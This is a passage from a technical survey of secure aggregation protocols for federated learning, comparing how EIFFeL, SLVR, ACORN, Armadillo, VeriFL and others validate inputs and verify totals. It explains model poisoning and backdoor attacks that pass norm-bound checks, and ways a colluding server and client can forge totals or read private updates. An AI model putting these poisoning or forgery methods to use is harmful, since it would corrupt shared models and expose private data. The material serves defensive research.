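In a hospital consortium, each hospital uses the finished model, and a server that damages it may lose nothing. Liao and colleagues consider commercial federated learning in which the clients don't want the server to see the finished model. A server in that position is a contractor, and it might gain from giving its clients a bad model if, for example, three banks train a fraud detector through a cloud company that sells a rival product. A company that keeps the model and sells it wants a model that works, but it might also want one that favours a paying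 customer.

Published statistics raise a similar problem, and the random noise that protects privacy makes it worse. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a publisher that biases its figures and blames any discrepancy on the noise. Sun and He (2025), in *VDDP*, give the example of a hospital that stores records on several departments' servers and answers an outside analyst's questions. The servers can protect themselves against one another by assuming that some of them are honest, but the analyst has no reason to accept that assumption and, because the records are private, cannot fully inspect the servers' work.

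In all these cases, the server can falsify the total without accepting a bad input. In EIFFeL's last step, the clients send their pieces of the sum only to the server, so it can decode 12 and announce 30. All the inputs are valid and the server has excluded nobody, so no client has anything to dispute. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues write that a malicious server could violate integrity only by accepting an invalid input, but this is true only of the integrity of the inputs.

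Sedimo and colleagues acknowledged in December 2025 that single-server protocols, including theirs, typically have this limit. They note that a corrupt server can spoil the result by sending clients the wrong instructions for encoding their data or by miscalculating the final answers. The input validation they suggest adding, such as EIFFeL's or ACORN's, would prevent neither.

The limit applies to protocols in which only the server sees the data needed to calculate the total. EIFFeL could avoid it with a small change. If the clients posted their pieces of the sum on the bulletin board, anyone could decode the total and compare it with the announced figure. The total would then be public, which may be acceptable in federated learning if the clients receive the new model anyway. The change still wouldn't stop a server from helping a client forge a proof.

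Liao and colleagues reverse EIFFeL's assumptions by allowing for a server that returns a false model and assuming that clients follow the protocol. They explicitly exclude clients who submit false information to help the server, saying that earlier work had shown verification to be infeasible in that case. Neither design therefore protects the result when a server and a client work together. Lesaignoux and colleagues consider malicious clients and a corrupt server at once, but they let the server see every client's update.

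### Poisoning within the rules

EIFFeL can enforce any pass-or-fail rule that can be checked on each client's update separately, so its protection is only as good as the rule. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested four rules against seven attacks and found that on the simpler image sets, checking hidden updates worked about as well as checking visible ones. They didn't show that the rules would stop an attacker who designs an update to pass them.

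*SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 clients, 10 of them malicious. It compared its own system with three kinds of rule that EIFFeL also supports. A norm bound limits the length of an update. A norm ball limits its distance from a reference update that the server computes on public data. A cosine test compares its direction with that of the previous round's total. Simple attacks, such as reversing the sign of an update, did little damage under any of these rules. In the adaptive attack, the malicious clients knew the rule and looked for the most harmful updates that would satisfy it.

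| Rule | MNIST, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, reversed signs | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm bound, set from clients' updates | 88% | 79% | 22% |
| Norm bound, set from public data | 45% | 80% | 12% |
| Norm ball | 97% | 78% | 29% |
| Cosine test | 86% | 78% | 22% |
| SLVR, accuracy version | 97% | 78% | 73% |

The figures give the model's accuracy after 500 rounds. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of image, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Under the adaptive attack, a norm bound set from public data left the model barely better than guessing, although every accepted malicious update was valid.

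SLVR replaces the fixed rule with a test on other clients' data. Each client splits its update and a few of its training examples among a group of computing servers. For each update, the servers pick a random panel of clients and measure how much the update improves the model's accuracy on each panel member's examples, without seeing the update or the examples. They discard the highest and lowest scores, average the rest and keep the updates with the best averages. With 10 malicious clients, the panel has 21 members, so most are honest even if every malicious client is on it. For the results in the table, Choi and colleagues also let the attackers set the scores from their own examples to the most damaging values.

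A client can't prove on its own that its update would pass such a test, because the result depends on data it doesn't have. That dependence also lets the test adapt when honest clients' data change. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume every honest client's update is valid. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues, some clients switched from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers. The rules based on public examples of handwriting then rejected every update from those clients, while SLVR accepted enough of them for the model to learn both tasks.

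The better protection requires more trust and much more computation. SLVR works only if fewer than half of the computing servers are corrupt, so it doesn't suit the single-server setting for which EIFFeL was built. Choi and colleagues timed it with three servers that followed the protocol, which is faster than defending against servers that don't. For a small model and 10 clients, the accuracy test took 13 seconds on a simulated local network and 110 seconds on a simulated long-distance one. For a larger image model and 20 clients, it took about 7 minutes and 58 minutes, respectively. They acknowledge that scaling SLVR to more clients and larger models still takes a lot of computation.

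SLVR also leaves the last step to a single central server. The computing servers send it the finished sum, and it updates the model and sends the new model to the clients, who cannot check that they received the correct one.

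## ACORN and Armadillo: what input validation costs with one server, and why the server is assumed semi-honest

EIFFeL has clients check one another because there is no second server to hold half of each update. In the other single-server approach, each client sends the server a zero-knowledge proof that its update obeys the rule. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues found that such proofs required too much computation. Better proof systems have since reduced this to seconds or minutes of computing per client, but the proofs also make it harder to guarantee privacy against a malicious server.

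### From RoFL to ACORN

*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) limits the norm, or length, of each client's update because this stops a simple and serious attack. In experiments on handwritten digits, one malicious client among 30 planted a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30, and the norm bound prevented this. The bound did not stop a client that took part in every round and targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. After 75 rounds the model misread half of them, though the client never exceeded the bound. Honest clients seldom have such examples, so their updates don't correct the error. Lycklama and colleagues consider this attack less of a concern in large deployments, where the server picks clients at random and a single phone rarely takes part twice in a short time.

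RoFL's clients commit separately to every entry of the update and prove that each entry is within range using Bulletproofs, a kind of zero-knowledge proof that stays short even for long statements. Although the proofs are small, the commitments are large, and for an update of 262,000 entries a client sends 51 megabytes, 48 times as much as it would without any protection.

To save computation, the server can test a random sample of the entries, chosen after the client has committed to all of them. If it tests 500 entries out of 10,000, a client that breaks the limit in 100 places goes undetected about 0.6% of the time, but a client that breaks it in one place goes undetected 95% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues argue that an attack through so few entries would have to be extremely sophisticated. But Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), discussing another system that samples entries, note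 in *ACORN* that an attacker can corrupt a model by changing one or a few entries by a large amount.

ACORN checks every entry and sends far less data. Each client commits to its whole update with a single 32-byte commitment, regardless of the update's length. With 1,000 clients and updates of 262,000 entries, each client exchanges about 1.03 megabytes, compared with 0.7 megabytes for the unprotected update.

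A proof about the sealed update isn't enough, because a client could seal one number and send another. In the example with three clients and arithmetic modulo 100, the pairwise masks add up to 65 for client 1, 30 for client 2 and 5 for client 3. These sum to 100, which is 0 modulo 100, so they cancel. If client 3 seals the valid input 4 but uses a mask of 55 instead of 5, it sends 59, the same value it would send for an input of 54 with the correct mask. It can still truthfully prove that 59 is its sealed input plus the mask it used.

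ACORN catches this by making the clients seal their masks as well. Proving that each mask came from the right secrets would take a lot of computation, so the clients prove only that the sealed masks add up to the value the server expects. Here they add up to 65 + 30 + 55 = 150, which is 50 modulo 100, instead of 0.

The server learns from this that someone cheated, but not who. The basic version, ACORN-detect, then abandons the round. The other version, ACORN-robust, requires each pair of clients that share a mask to make matching commitments to it, so the server can use a mismatch to identify the cheating client and remove its input. Two malicious clients in a pair can hide a mismatch from the server, so ACORN-robust makes clients commit before they know who their partners will be. Finding all the cheating clients can take many further rounds.

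Ma and colleagues later found a fault in ACORN-detect. If an honest client goes offline between sending its masked update and helping to check the masks, the check fails and the server abandons the round, even though nobody cheated. Their fix adds one round of communication.

### Proving that a hidden number is within bounds

ACORN and Armadillo both prove norm bounds with sums of squares. Suppose the rule says that x must lie between −10 and 10, so the bound B is 10. Then x obeys the rule exactly when B² − x² is not negative. By a theorem of Lagrange's, every whole number that isn't negative is the sum of four squares. If x is 4, the difference is 100 − 16 = 84, which is 81 + 1 + 1 + 1, so

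10² = 4² + 9² + 1² + 1² + 1².

The client seals its value, 4, along with the numbers 9, 1, 1 and 1, and proves that the five squares add up to 100. A client with the value 54 would need four other squares that add up to 100 − 2,916 = −2,816, which is impossible.

In modular arithmetic, though, a negative number can equal a sum of squares. Modulo 97, −2,816 is the same as 94, which is 9² + 3² + 2² + 0². A client could seal 54, 9, 3, 2 and 0, and the equation would hold. To prevent this, the client must also prove that its sealed numbers are too small for their squares to wrap around the modulus.

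This second proof can be very loose. Armadillo's modulus is about 2²⁵², so the sealed numbers only have to stay below about 2¹²⁴, while the entries in its experiments are at most 6. The client computes 128 random combinations of its sealed numbers, each time adding some, subtracting others and leaving out about half. It blinds the results and shows the server that they are small. Each combination misses an enormous entry with probability at most 1/2, so all 128 miss it with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

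Armadillo also reduces the number of extra values the client needs from four to three, because 4(B² − x²) + 1 is always the sum of three squares if x is within bounds. For example, with B = 10 and x = 4, it is 337, which is 16² + 9² + 0².

A limit on the largest entry (L-infinity) needs one such equation per entry, while a limit on the vector's Euclidean length (L2) needs only one equation and four extra numbers, regardless of how many entries the vector has. For a vector of about 16,000 entries, an Armadillo client takes 5.8 seconds to prove an L-infinity bound and 2.1 seconds to prove an L2 bound.

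### How Armadillo adds up the updates

Armadillo, like ACORN-robust, aims to remove bad inputs and still finish the aggregation, but it takes fewer rounds of communication. Instead of pairwise masks, it uses encryption in which ciphertexts can be added together. The sum of the ciphertexts is an encryption of the sum of the updates, and the sum of the clients' keys decrypts it.

In a small version with arithmetic modulo 1,009, each client picks a secret key and a tiny random error, and sends 200 × key + error + 20 × input. The numbers 200 and 20 are public. The clients with inputs 3, 5 and 4 might compute

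- 200 × 17 + 1 + 20 × 3 = 3,461, which is 434;
- 200 × 42 − 1 + 20 × 5 = 8,499, which is 427;
- 200 × 30 + 1 + 20 × 4 = 6,081, which is 27.

The server adds these up to get 888. If it also learns that the keys add up to 89, it subtracts 200 × 89 = 17,800, which is 647 after modular reduction, and gets 241. Dividing by 20 and rounding gives 12. Rounding removes the errors, but privacy depends on them. In the real protocol, one key of 256 numbers encrypts thousands of entries, each with its own public multipliers. Without the errors, a server that knew 256 entries of an update could solve for the key and read the rest.

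The server must learn the sum of the keys without learning any single key. Since a key is much shorter than an update, a small committee of clients can handle this step. Ma and colleagues use a committee of 512, drawn at random in advance. A round works as follows:

1. Each client encrypts its update and splits its key into 512 pieces, one for each committee member. It seals its update, key and pieces in commitments. It then proves that its ciphertext contains the sealed update under the sealed key, that the pieces belong to that key, and that the update obeys the norm bounds. It sends everything to the server, with each piece encrypted for the member that should receive it.
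2. The server drops the clients whose proofs fail and forwards the other clients' pieces to the committee. Each member decrypts its pieces and compares them with the commitments. If a piece doesn't match, the member sends the server a complaint with evidence.
3. The server checks the complaints, removes the clients that sent bad pieces and tells the committee who is left. Each member adds up its pieces for those clients and returns the result. The server recovers the sum of the keys and decrypts the total.

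Every member must add up pieces from the same clients, or the server can't combine the subtotals. If each member ignored bad pieces, a malicious client could make their lists of clients differ by sending a good piece to one member and a bad piece to another. The members use the complaints to agree on which clients to include.

The pieces are points on a curve, as in EIFFeL, but one curve hides all 256 numbers of the key, so each member receives only one piece from each client. Any 332 pieces recover the key, but 76 members who pool their pieces learn nothing about it. The server can also correct false subtotals from malicious members. If at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out, the chance of drawing a committee that is too unreliable is below 2⁻⁵¹.

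Clients outside the committee send one message and can then go offline. In the third step, the server alone decrypts the total, so the clients still can't check it. Another protocol could reuse the commitments they sent to make that check possible.

### What the proofs cost

In the current version of their paper, Ma and colleagues timed a client on one thread of an Apple M4 processor. The committee had 512 members, every entry of the vector had to be between −6 and 6, and the vector's length could be at most 512.

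| Work for one client | About 1,000 entries | About 16,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the update and sharing the key | 0.06 s | 0.2 s |
| Proving that it did so correctly | 0.5 s | 7.0 s |
| Proving the norm bounds | 0.5 s | 7.9 s |
| Total | 1.1 s | 15 s |

The proofs make the client's work take about 18 times as long for the short vector and about 70 times as long for the long one, where it would otherwise take a fraction of a second. The norm bounds account for only about half of the added time. Most of the rest goes into proving that the random errors in the encryption are small, which matters because a large error also changes the total. In the example above, an error of 20 would raise the total by 1 whatever the client had proved about its input.

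Bell and colleagues found a similar gap for ACORN-detect with 500 clients and 16-bit entries. On a laptop, masking an update of 65,000 entries took 65 milliseconds without input validation, while the client's whole computation with validation took 18.8 seconds. On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, the computations took about three times as long.

The burden looks smaller next to a client's training time. The next table gives Bell and colleagues' figures for one client's time per round, including local training, with and without a bound on the update's length.

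| Model | Parameters | Without validation | With validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 19,000 | 1.2 s | 6.7 s |
| Small image model | 62,000 | 0.9 s | 18.8 s |
| Larger image model | 273,000 | 20.9 s | 100 s |
| Text model | 818,000 | 285 s | 520 s |

Validation made rounds 21 times as long for the small image model, because training took less than a second, but less than twice as long for the text model. It increased the data that a client exchanged by at most 5%.

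Armadillo takes about 1.6 times as much client computation as ACORN-robust, but it finishes sooner because it needs fewer rounds. Armadillo always takes three rounds, while the number in ACORN-robust grows as 6 + log n for n clients. With 500 to 2,000 clients, of whom 1% to 10% are malicious, ACORN-robust needs 9 to 13 rounds.

Each round adds time because the server has to wait for slow phones. Suppose a protocol can tolerate losing 10% of its clients in total. Over three rounds it can lose about 3.3% in each, and in a simulation by Ma and colleagues with 1,000 clients, the server could then end each round after 12 seconds. Over nine rounds it can lose only 1.1% in each, so the server had to wait 22.5 seconds every time. Armadillo finished in 37 to 55 seconds and ACORN-robust in 203 to 341 seconds, so Armadillo was 3.9 to 8.9 times faster.

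Both sets of times come from a network simulator. Bell and colleagues never built ACORN-robust, so Ma and colleagues estimated its clients' computation by counting operations. They left out its server's computation, which favours ACORN-robust in the comparison.

Armadillo's weakness is long updates. It encrypts with the same large modulus that its proofs use, so each entry takes 32 bytes even if its value is at most 6. A client with 16,000 entries sends 660 kilobytes. At 32 bytes per entry, an update of 262,000 entries would take about 8.5 megabytes, while Bell and colleagues put ACORN-robust at 1.35 megabytes for 1,000 clients. Armadillo is designed for small models on phones and similar devices, and has been tested only on updates of up to about 16,000 entries.

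### How an input proof can undermine a privacy proof

The 2017 protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues keeps inputs private even from a malicious server. Armadillo and ACORN-robust do so only if the server is semi-honest, although it may collude with malicious clients. EIFFeL's argument about incentives can't justify this weaker guarantee, because a company that has no reason to accept invalid inputs may well have a reason to read the valid ones.

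Ma and colleagues attribute the restriction to how cryptographers prove privacy. Cryptographers imagine a simulator, a program that is given only the total and has to fake every message the server would receive. If the server can't distinguish the fakes from real messages, the real messages can't reveal anything beyond the total.

Consider the three clients with inputs 3, 5 and 4 again, with arithmetic modulo 100. In the 2017 protocol, each client adds a second mask of its own, besides the pairwise masks. It computes this mask by putting a secret seed through a scrambling function, such as a hash function. At the end, the server receives the seeds of the clients that stayed and subtracts their masks. Leaving the pairwise masks aside, the simulator proceeds like this:

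1. It doesn't know the inputs, so it sends random numbers, say 68, 35 and 9.
2. The malicious server decides whose messages to count. It might claim that client 3 has dropped out. Only now does the simulator learn that it must produce a total of 8, not 12.
3. The numbers 68 and 35 add up to 103, or 3. To leave 8, the masks of clients 1 and 2 must add up to 95. The proof treats the hash function as a table of random values that the simulator fills in when someone first looks up an entry. Nobody has looked up these two seeds yet, so the simulator enters 60 for one and 35 for the other.
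4. The server looks up the seeds, subtracts the masks and gets 8.

The simulator succeeds because it can choose the masks after the server has made its decision. Cryptographers call this programming the random oracle, and Ma and colleagues list several privacy proofs for secure aggregation that depend on it.

Input validation takes this freedom away. If a client has to prove that its message is a valid input plus the correct mask, it must commit to the mask when it sends the message. The simulator can fake the proof, but it must also commit to a number for each mask in step 1. Suppose it commits to 50, 30 and 20, which add up to 0 modulo 100 and give the correct total of 12 for all three clients. If the server drops client 3, the other two masks add up to 80, and the total comes out as 23 instead of 8. Masks of 60 and 35 would give 8, but the simulator can't switch to them because the commitments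 are binding.

This problem doesn't arise with a semi-honest server, because such a server doesn't invent dropouts, and Ma and colleagues give their simulator the set of dropouts at the start.

The conflict rules out one way of proving privacy, but it doesn't show that a malicious server could learn anything. Ma and colleagues stress that a protocol with input validation and privacy against a malicious server may still exist. They mention two ways around the problem. Clients could split their whole updates into pieces, as they do in EIFFeL, so that the proof doesn't need to choose masks late, but the committee would then receive much more data. Alternatively, the proof could give the simulator a trapdoor, a secret that lets it open a commitment to a different value.

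The second way depends on the type of commitment. ACORN and Armadillo use Pedersen commitments, which have such a trapdoor in principle. Anyone who knew how the commitments' public numbers relate to one another could open a commitment to any value, though nobody should know this. Bell and colleagues use this property in another part of their security argument. The objection is strongest for RoFL, whose commitments have only one possible opening and so cannot have a trapdoor.

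### Attacks through the complaint and removal steps

Even with a better proof technique, Armadillo wouldn't be private against a malicious server, because its complaint step allows an attack. When a committee member receives a piece that doesn't match its commitment, the member reveals the secret that decrypts that piece, along with a proof that the secret is genuine, so the server can verify that the piece is bad. This is harmless if the client cheated.

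A malicious server could forward an encrypted piece of an honest client's key to a committee member with the wrong commitment. The member would see the mismatch and complain, and the complaint would reveal the piece. If the server did this to 332 members, it could recover the key and read the client's update.

Armadillo does prevent a related attack by clients. A malicious client could copy an honest client's encrypted pieces, submit them as its own with false commitments, and wait for the committee's complaints to reveal the pieces. Armadillo therefore ties each ciphertext to one round, one sender and one recipient. A copy submitted by another client is invalid, and a committee member can report it without decrypting it.

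ACORN-robust has a similar weakness. To remove a cheating client's input, the server collects all of that client's masks, which also lets it read the input. A malicious server could therefore falsely accuse an honest client and read its update. Ma and colleagues suggest that the server could be required to present evidence with each accusation, which would require more communication. Bell and colleagues thought an extension to malicious servers seemed possible and left it to future work.

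### Conflicting claims about malicious servers

Lycklama and colleagues state that RoFL keeps inputs private from a malicious server because it inherits this property from the underlying secure aggregation protocol. The conflict described above is a reason to doubt that the property still holds once input proofs are added. Bell and colleagues rate RoFL as secure only against a semi-honest server in their comparison of protocols.

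Bell and colleagues claim that ACORN-detect is secure against a malicious server, provided that the server behaves honestly while clients exchange their keys. Ma and colleagues object that neither RoFL nor ACORN-detect comes with a formal proof. However, Bell and colleagues refer readers to a formal proof in the longer version of their paper (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2022), first posted in October 2022 and revised in August 2023. They say the part about malicious servers closely follows the proof of an earlier protocol from 2020. Ma and colleagues list that earlier proof among those in which the simulator chooses masks late, so the claim for ACORN-detect depends on whether its simulator can reopen the commitments.

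| System | If a client cheats | Privacy against the server | Basis for the privacy claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoFL | the server abandons the round | claimed for a malicious server | inherited from the underlying protocol |
| ACORN-detect | the server abandons the round | claimed for a malicious server | a proof that Ma and colleagues dispute |
| ACORN-robust | the server removes the input | semi-honest server only | a proof for that case |
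| Armadillo | the server removes the input | semi-honest server only | a proof for that case |

A tick in a paper's comparison table is therefore a poor guide, and it is safer to check what each system's own theorem assumes about the server. Ma and colleagues, for example, mark EIFFeL as robust in their comparison table, but write in their discussion of related work that it doesn't guarantee an honest server the correct sum when clients misbehave.

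## VeriFL and its successors: clients that check the server's total

ACORN and Armadillo protect a server from its clients. When a consortium of banks or hospitals rents its server, it is the clients who need protection, because they use the model themselves. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) describes such a server as a coordinator that doesn't own the model and has no long-term stake in its quality. It could skip work, or sabotage updates to favour one institution over its rivals.

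The clients in this setting are few and know one another, and a hospital that submits bad data damages a model that its own doctors will use. This is the argument for verifying results without validating inputs, and it mirrors EIFFeL's argument about the server's incentives.

Testing the finished model cannot replace checking the sum. In *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) cite a theoretical result that an untrusted party can train a model with a backdoor that no efficient test can detect. An accuracy test could also fail to reveal that the server left out one hospital's patients.

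Xu, Li and colleagues (2020) present *VerifyNet*, which first appeared in 2019, as the first federated learning framework that both protects privacy and lets clients check the server. The server has to give every client a proof that the total is correct. According to Zhou, VerifyNet uses homomorphic hashes and zero-knowledge proofs, and has heavy communication and slow verification. *VeriFL* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2020) kept the homomorphic hash and made the check much lighter.

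### A fingerprint that adds up

In a small version of the VeriFL check, the hash of a number is 2 raised to that number, modulo 59. The three clients with inputs 3, 5 and 4 compute 2³ = 8, 2⁵ = 32 and 2⁴ = 16. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so the product of the hashes must equal the hash of the inputs' sum. The product is 8 × 32 × 16 = 4,096, which is 25 modulo 59.

If the server reports 12, each client computes 2¹², which reduces to 25, and accepts the total. If the server reports 13, each client computes 2¹³, which reduces to 50, and rejects it.

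The powers of 2 modulo 59 repeat after 58 steps, so 12 and 70 have the same hash. The clients therefore have to add their inputs modulo 58. In the real protocol this modulus is a prime number with dozens of digits.

One hash can cover a whole vector if each position has its own public base. With the bases 2 and 6, the hash of (3, 1) is 2³ × 6 = 48. The hash is secure only if nobody knows a relation between the bases. If the second base were 8, which is 2³, then (3, 0) and (0, 1) would both have the hash 8, and the server could replace one with the other. In the large groups that real systems use, finding such a relation means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and nobody knows a fast way to do that on ordinary computers. The server must not be able to choose the bases, because it could build in a relation.

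The hash is short regardless of the vector's length. Guo and colleagues report that the data exchanged for the check grows with the number of clients but not with the length of the vector. If a hash takes 32 bytes, a client in a group of 1,000 downloads about 32 kilobytes of hashes, whether the vector has 100 entries or 100,000. The computation still grows with the length, because a client does one exponentiation per entry.

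### Recognising a client by its hash

To multiply the hashes together, the clients have to see them. In the original protocol, they first committed to the hashes and opened the commitments when it was time to check the total. But the hash involves no randomness, so the same input always gives the same hash, and anyone can work out the hashes of all eleven inputs that the rule allows:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
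|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 21 |

The commitments hid the hashes only until the check. Client 3 published 16, so its input was 4. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, dates the discovery of this leak to May 2022 and credits Jinhyun So with helping to spot it.

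The damage depends on how many inputs are plausible. If a client reports its age group as a list of ten entries with a single 1, an attacker can try all ten possible inputs, but it can't try every plausible set of 100,000 unpredictable model parameters. A privacy guarantee has to hold for every input, though, so the original proof failed.

Verification data has leaked whole models too. In *VerSA*, Hahn, Kim and colleagues (2023) attacked an earlier scheme's verification mechanism, recovering 98% of the encrypted local models within 21 hours, and proposed a replacement. Zhou notes that other researchers later found problems in VerSA as well, and broke a two-party scheme called VOSA. Given this record, a new verifiable scheme needs to be examined for what its check reveals as well as for whether it catches a false total.

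### Commit, publish, unmask

Guo repaired VeriFL by having the clients hash their masked inputs. Suppose the three clients compute the masks 20, 41 and 7 from secret seeds. They also use pairwise masks, which cancel as before and which this example leaves out. A round then has three stages:

1. **Commit.** Each client commits to its seed. It also splits the seed among the other clients so that they can recover it if the client drops out.
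2. **Publish.** The clients send the masked inputs 23, 46 and 11, with the hashes 47, 26 and 42. The server sends everyone the hashes and the masked total, which is 80, or 22 modulo 58. The product of the hashes is 53 modulo 59, and so is 2²².
3. **Unmask.** The clients open their commitments. The masks add up to 68, which is 10 modulo 58, and 22 − 10 = 12.

Trying the eleven allowed inputs no longer works, because client 3's hash, 42, is computed from the masked value 11, which any input could have produced.

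The order of the stages protects the total against a server that colludes with a client. Without the commitments, client 3 could wait until the others had revealed 20 and 41, then claim that its own mask was 47 instead of 7. The masks would add up to 108, which is 50 modulo 58, and the total would become 22 − 50 = −28, which is 30 modulo 58. The hashes wouldn't expose this because they cover only the masked total. The commitments prevent it because client 3 can open only the mask it committed to. Client 3 can still submit any input, but it has to choose that input before it or the server can learn the honest clients' total.

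Nobody holds a secret checking key, so a corrupt client has none to leak. Guo proves the repaired protocol secure against a malicious server that colludes with fewer than min(t, 2t − N) clients, where N is the number of clients and t is the number that must stay until the end. With 100 clients and t = 67, the protocol tolerates up to 33 malicious clients.

The limit 2t − N comes from a step between the second and third stages, in which the clients sign the list of hashes and commitments they received. A client continues only if at least t clients signed the same list. To get two groups to continue with different lists, the server would need 67 signatures on each. Any two sets of 67 out of 100 clients have at least 34 members in common, so at least one honest client would have to sign both lists. As a result, all honest clients whose check succeeds hold the same total.

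The repair keeps the short hashes but requires six rounds of messages, twice as many as Armadillo. To save computation, clients can check several rounds of training together. If the masked totals of two rounds are p₁ and p₂ and the combined hashes are h₁ and h₂, a client picks random numbers a₁ and a₂ and tests whether

hash(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂) = h₁^a₁ × h₂^a₂.

This takes one long hash instead of two, and a false total passes the check with only negligible probability. But clients may train on a false total before they discover it.

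### A correct total that is too small

Now suppose client 3 submits 54. Its hash is 48, and the product 8 × 32 × 48 is 16 modulo 59. The total is 62, which is 4 modulo 58, and the hash of 4 is also 16. The clients accept the total, as they would under any scheme that checks only the sum. (The masks don't change this, so they are left out here.)

The accepted total of 4 is smaller than the 8 that the two honest clients contributed, because the full sum wrapped around the modulus and the 54 acted as −4. The total is still correct modulo 58, which is all the protocol guarantees.

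Guo states that the repaired protocol doesn't prevent a malicious client from making the sum wrap around the modulus. It also doesn't prevent poisoning or attempts to infer private data from the total. The real modulus is so large that honest inputs never come near it, but a malicious client can wrap the sum with a single entry by submitting the modulus minus 4. Guo suggests range proofs as a remedy but calls them inefficient. Norm-bound proofs such as Armadillo's would also work.

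Even recipients who care only about the total need input checks if a client may be malicious. The hash lets them verify that the server added correctly, but they read the result as an ordinary sum, which is correct only if all the inputs are small.

### Signatures that the server can combine

Later designs try to make the check more efficient or reduce the number of messages. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses signatures that can be added together. Each client signs its update with a private key and posts the matching public key on a bulletin board. The server combines the signatures into one, and the clients check that signature against the total and the public keys of the clients that took part. They no longer have to download a separate hash from every other client.

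If the server adds 18 to the total, it also needs a valid signature on 18, which it can't produce without a registered client's private key. Anyone, including an outside auditor, can run the check because the checking keys are public. The scheme needs a trusted party to generate its public parameters at the start, but that party can then go offline.

One client colluding with the server can defeat this, as in Zhou's scheme. Once the server knows that the true total is 12, client 3 can sign 22 in place of 4, and the combined signature on 30 is valid. Unlike the repaired VeriFL, Bottoni and colleagues' scheme doesn't have clients commit to their inputs before the server learns the total. The attack works even though the server still can't forge an honest client's contribution.

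Their protocol also appears to bring back the flaw in the original VeriFL. Each client signs its unmasked update and sends the signature to the server. The server can then run the public check for client 3 alone, trying 0, 1, 2 and so on until the signature matches at 4. The signature scheme is "context-hiding", meaning the combined signature reveals nothing beyond the total, but the server also sees the separate signatures. Counts and histograms would be vulnerable to this guessing, though long, unpredictable updates would resist it.

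*PriVeriFL* also combines a homomorphic hash with signatures. It has two versions because a server could collude with a malicious participant to attack the encryption. The second version prevents this with threshold encryption, in which several parties must cooperate to decrypt anything.

### Secret tags and two servers

Public hashes and signatures require a slow operation for every entry in the vector. The tags in Zhou's scheme need only ordinary multiplication by the clients' shared secret key, which holds one multiplier per entry.

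Suppose the updates have two entries, all arithmetic is modulo 101, and the key for this round is (7, 20). Each client multiplies its entries by the key and adds up the results to get a tag:

- client 1 holds (3, 1), so its tag is 21 + 20 = 41;
- client 2 holds (5, 0), so its tag is 35;
- client 3 holds (4, 2), so its tag is 28 + 40 = 68.

The tags add up to 144, which is 43 modulo 101. The true total is (12, 3), and 12 × 7 + 3 × 20 is also 144, so the clients accept it. If the server reports (13, 3) instead, they get 151, which is 50 modulo 101, and reject it.

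Clients in this scheme download the total from a computation server and the tag from a verification server, and each server has only a share of either. If the computation server's shares of the tags add up to 60 and the verification server's add up to 84, the combined tag is 144. The individual tags stay hidden, so a server that later obtains the key can't use them to test guesses about a client's input. The scheme by Bottoni and colleagues lacks this precaution.

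The clients derive the key from two secrets, one from each server, so neither server can compute it alone. A single server can only guess, and with Zhou's modulus of about 2⁶⁰, a forgery succeeds about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

Every client holds the whole key, so one dishonest client can ruin the check for all the others. Without changing its own input, client 3 can give the key to the computation server, which can then add 1 to the first entry of the total and 7 to its subtotal of the tags. The tags then add up to 67 + 84 = 151, which matches the false total (13, 3), so every honest client accepts it.

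Zhou's assumption that the clients follow the protocol is hard to reconcile with the reasons for distrusting the server. If the server might sabotage the model to favour one bank over its rivals, as Qin and colleagues suggest, the favoured bank is the client most likely to give it the key.

Tags can also miss a sum that wraps around. An overflow makes the check fail only if the tags and the totals use different moduli. Zhou writes that the check fails if the total overflows, but the version that Zhou timed uses the same prime for both. In the example, two honest clients with inputs 60 and 50 would get a total of 110, which is 9 modulo 101. With the multiplier 7, their tags are 16 and 47, which add up to 63, the same as 9 × 7, so the check passes. Giving the tags their own modulus would catch accidental overflows, but it wouldn't stop a malicious client, which can compute a matching tag for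 a negative input.

### Leaving the check to a third server

Zhou's clients and VeriFL's have to stay online to check the total. *SealAgg* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets clients leave as soon as they have uploaded their updates. Before encrypting its update, each client adds two hidden projections, which are weighted sums of the entries, much like Zhou's tags. It also adds a "heartbeat", a value that ties the update to its context. Three servers with different roles add up these values along with the updates, then use them to check the total without the clients' help.

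The clients' projections add up to the projection of the total only if all the clients use the same weights. Each client must therefore be able to compute with the secret weights, and a client that passed them to the server would presumably enable it to forge a total, as in Zhou's scheme.

SealAgg also changes who gets the assurance. A hospital that has gone offline checks nothing itself and has to trust the servers that did the checking. The servers' assurance is useful if the hospitals run one of the three servers or trust its operator, but it gives them little if one contractor supplies all three.

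### Clients that the server leaves out

In schemes where clients check the sum, the check covers only the clients that the server lists as participants. Suppose the server drops client 1 and reports a total of 9 for clients 2 and 3. Their hashes multiply to 32 × 16 = 512, which is 2⁹, so the check succeeds. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2026) explain in *FOVA* that a protocol that tolerates dropouts has to accept this weaker guarantee, because nobody can distinguish a client that the server ignored from one that lost its connection. In the repaired VeriFL with 100 clients and t = 67, the server can leave out up to 33 clients.

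A consortium can deal with this outside the protocol. If the list names the participants, a hospital that uploaded its update but isn't on it can complain to the others, whereas the owner of one phone among thousands has nobody to complain to.

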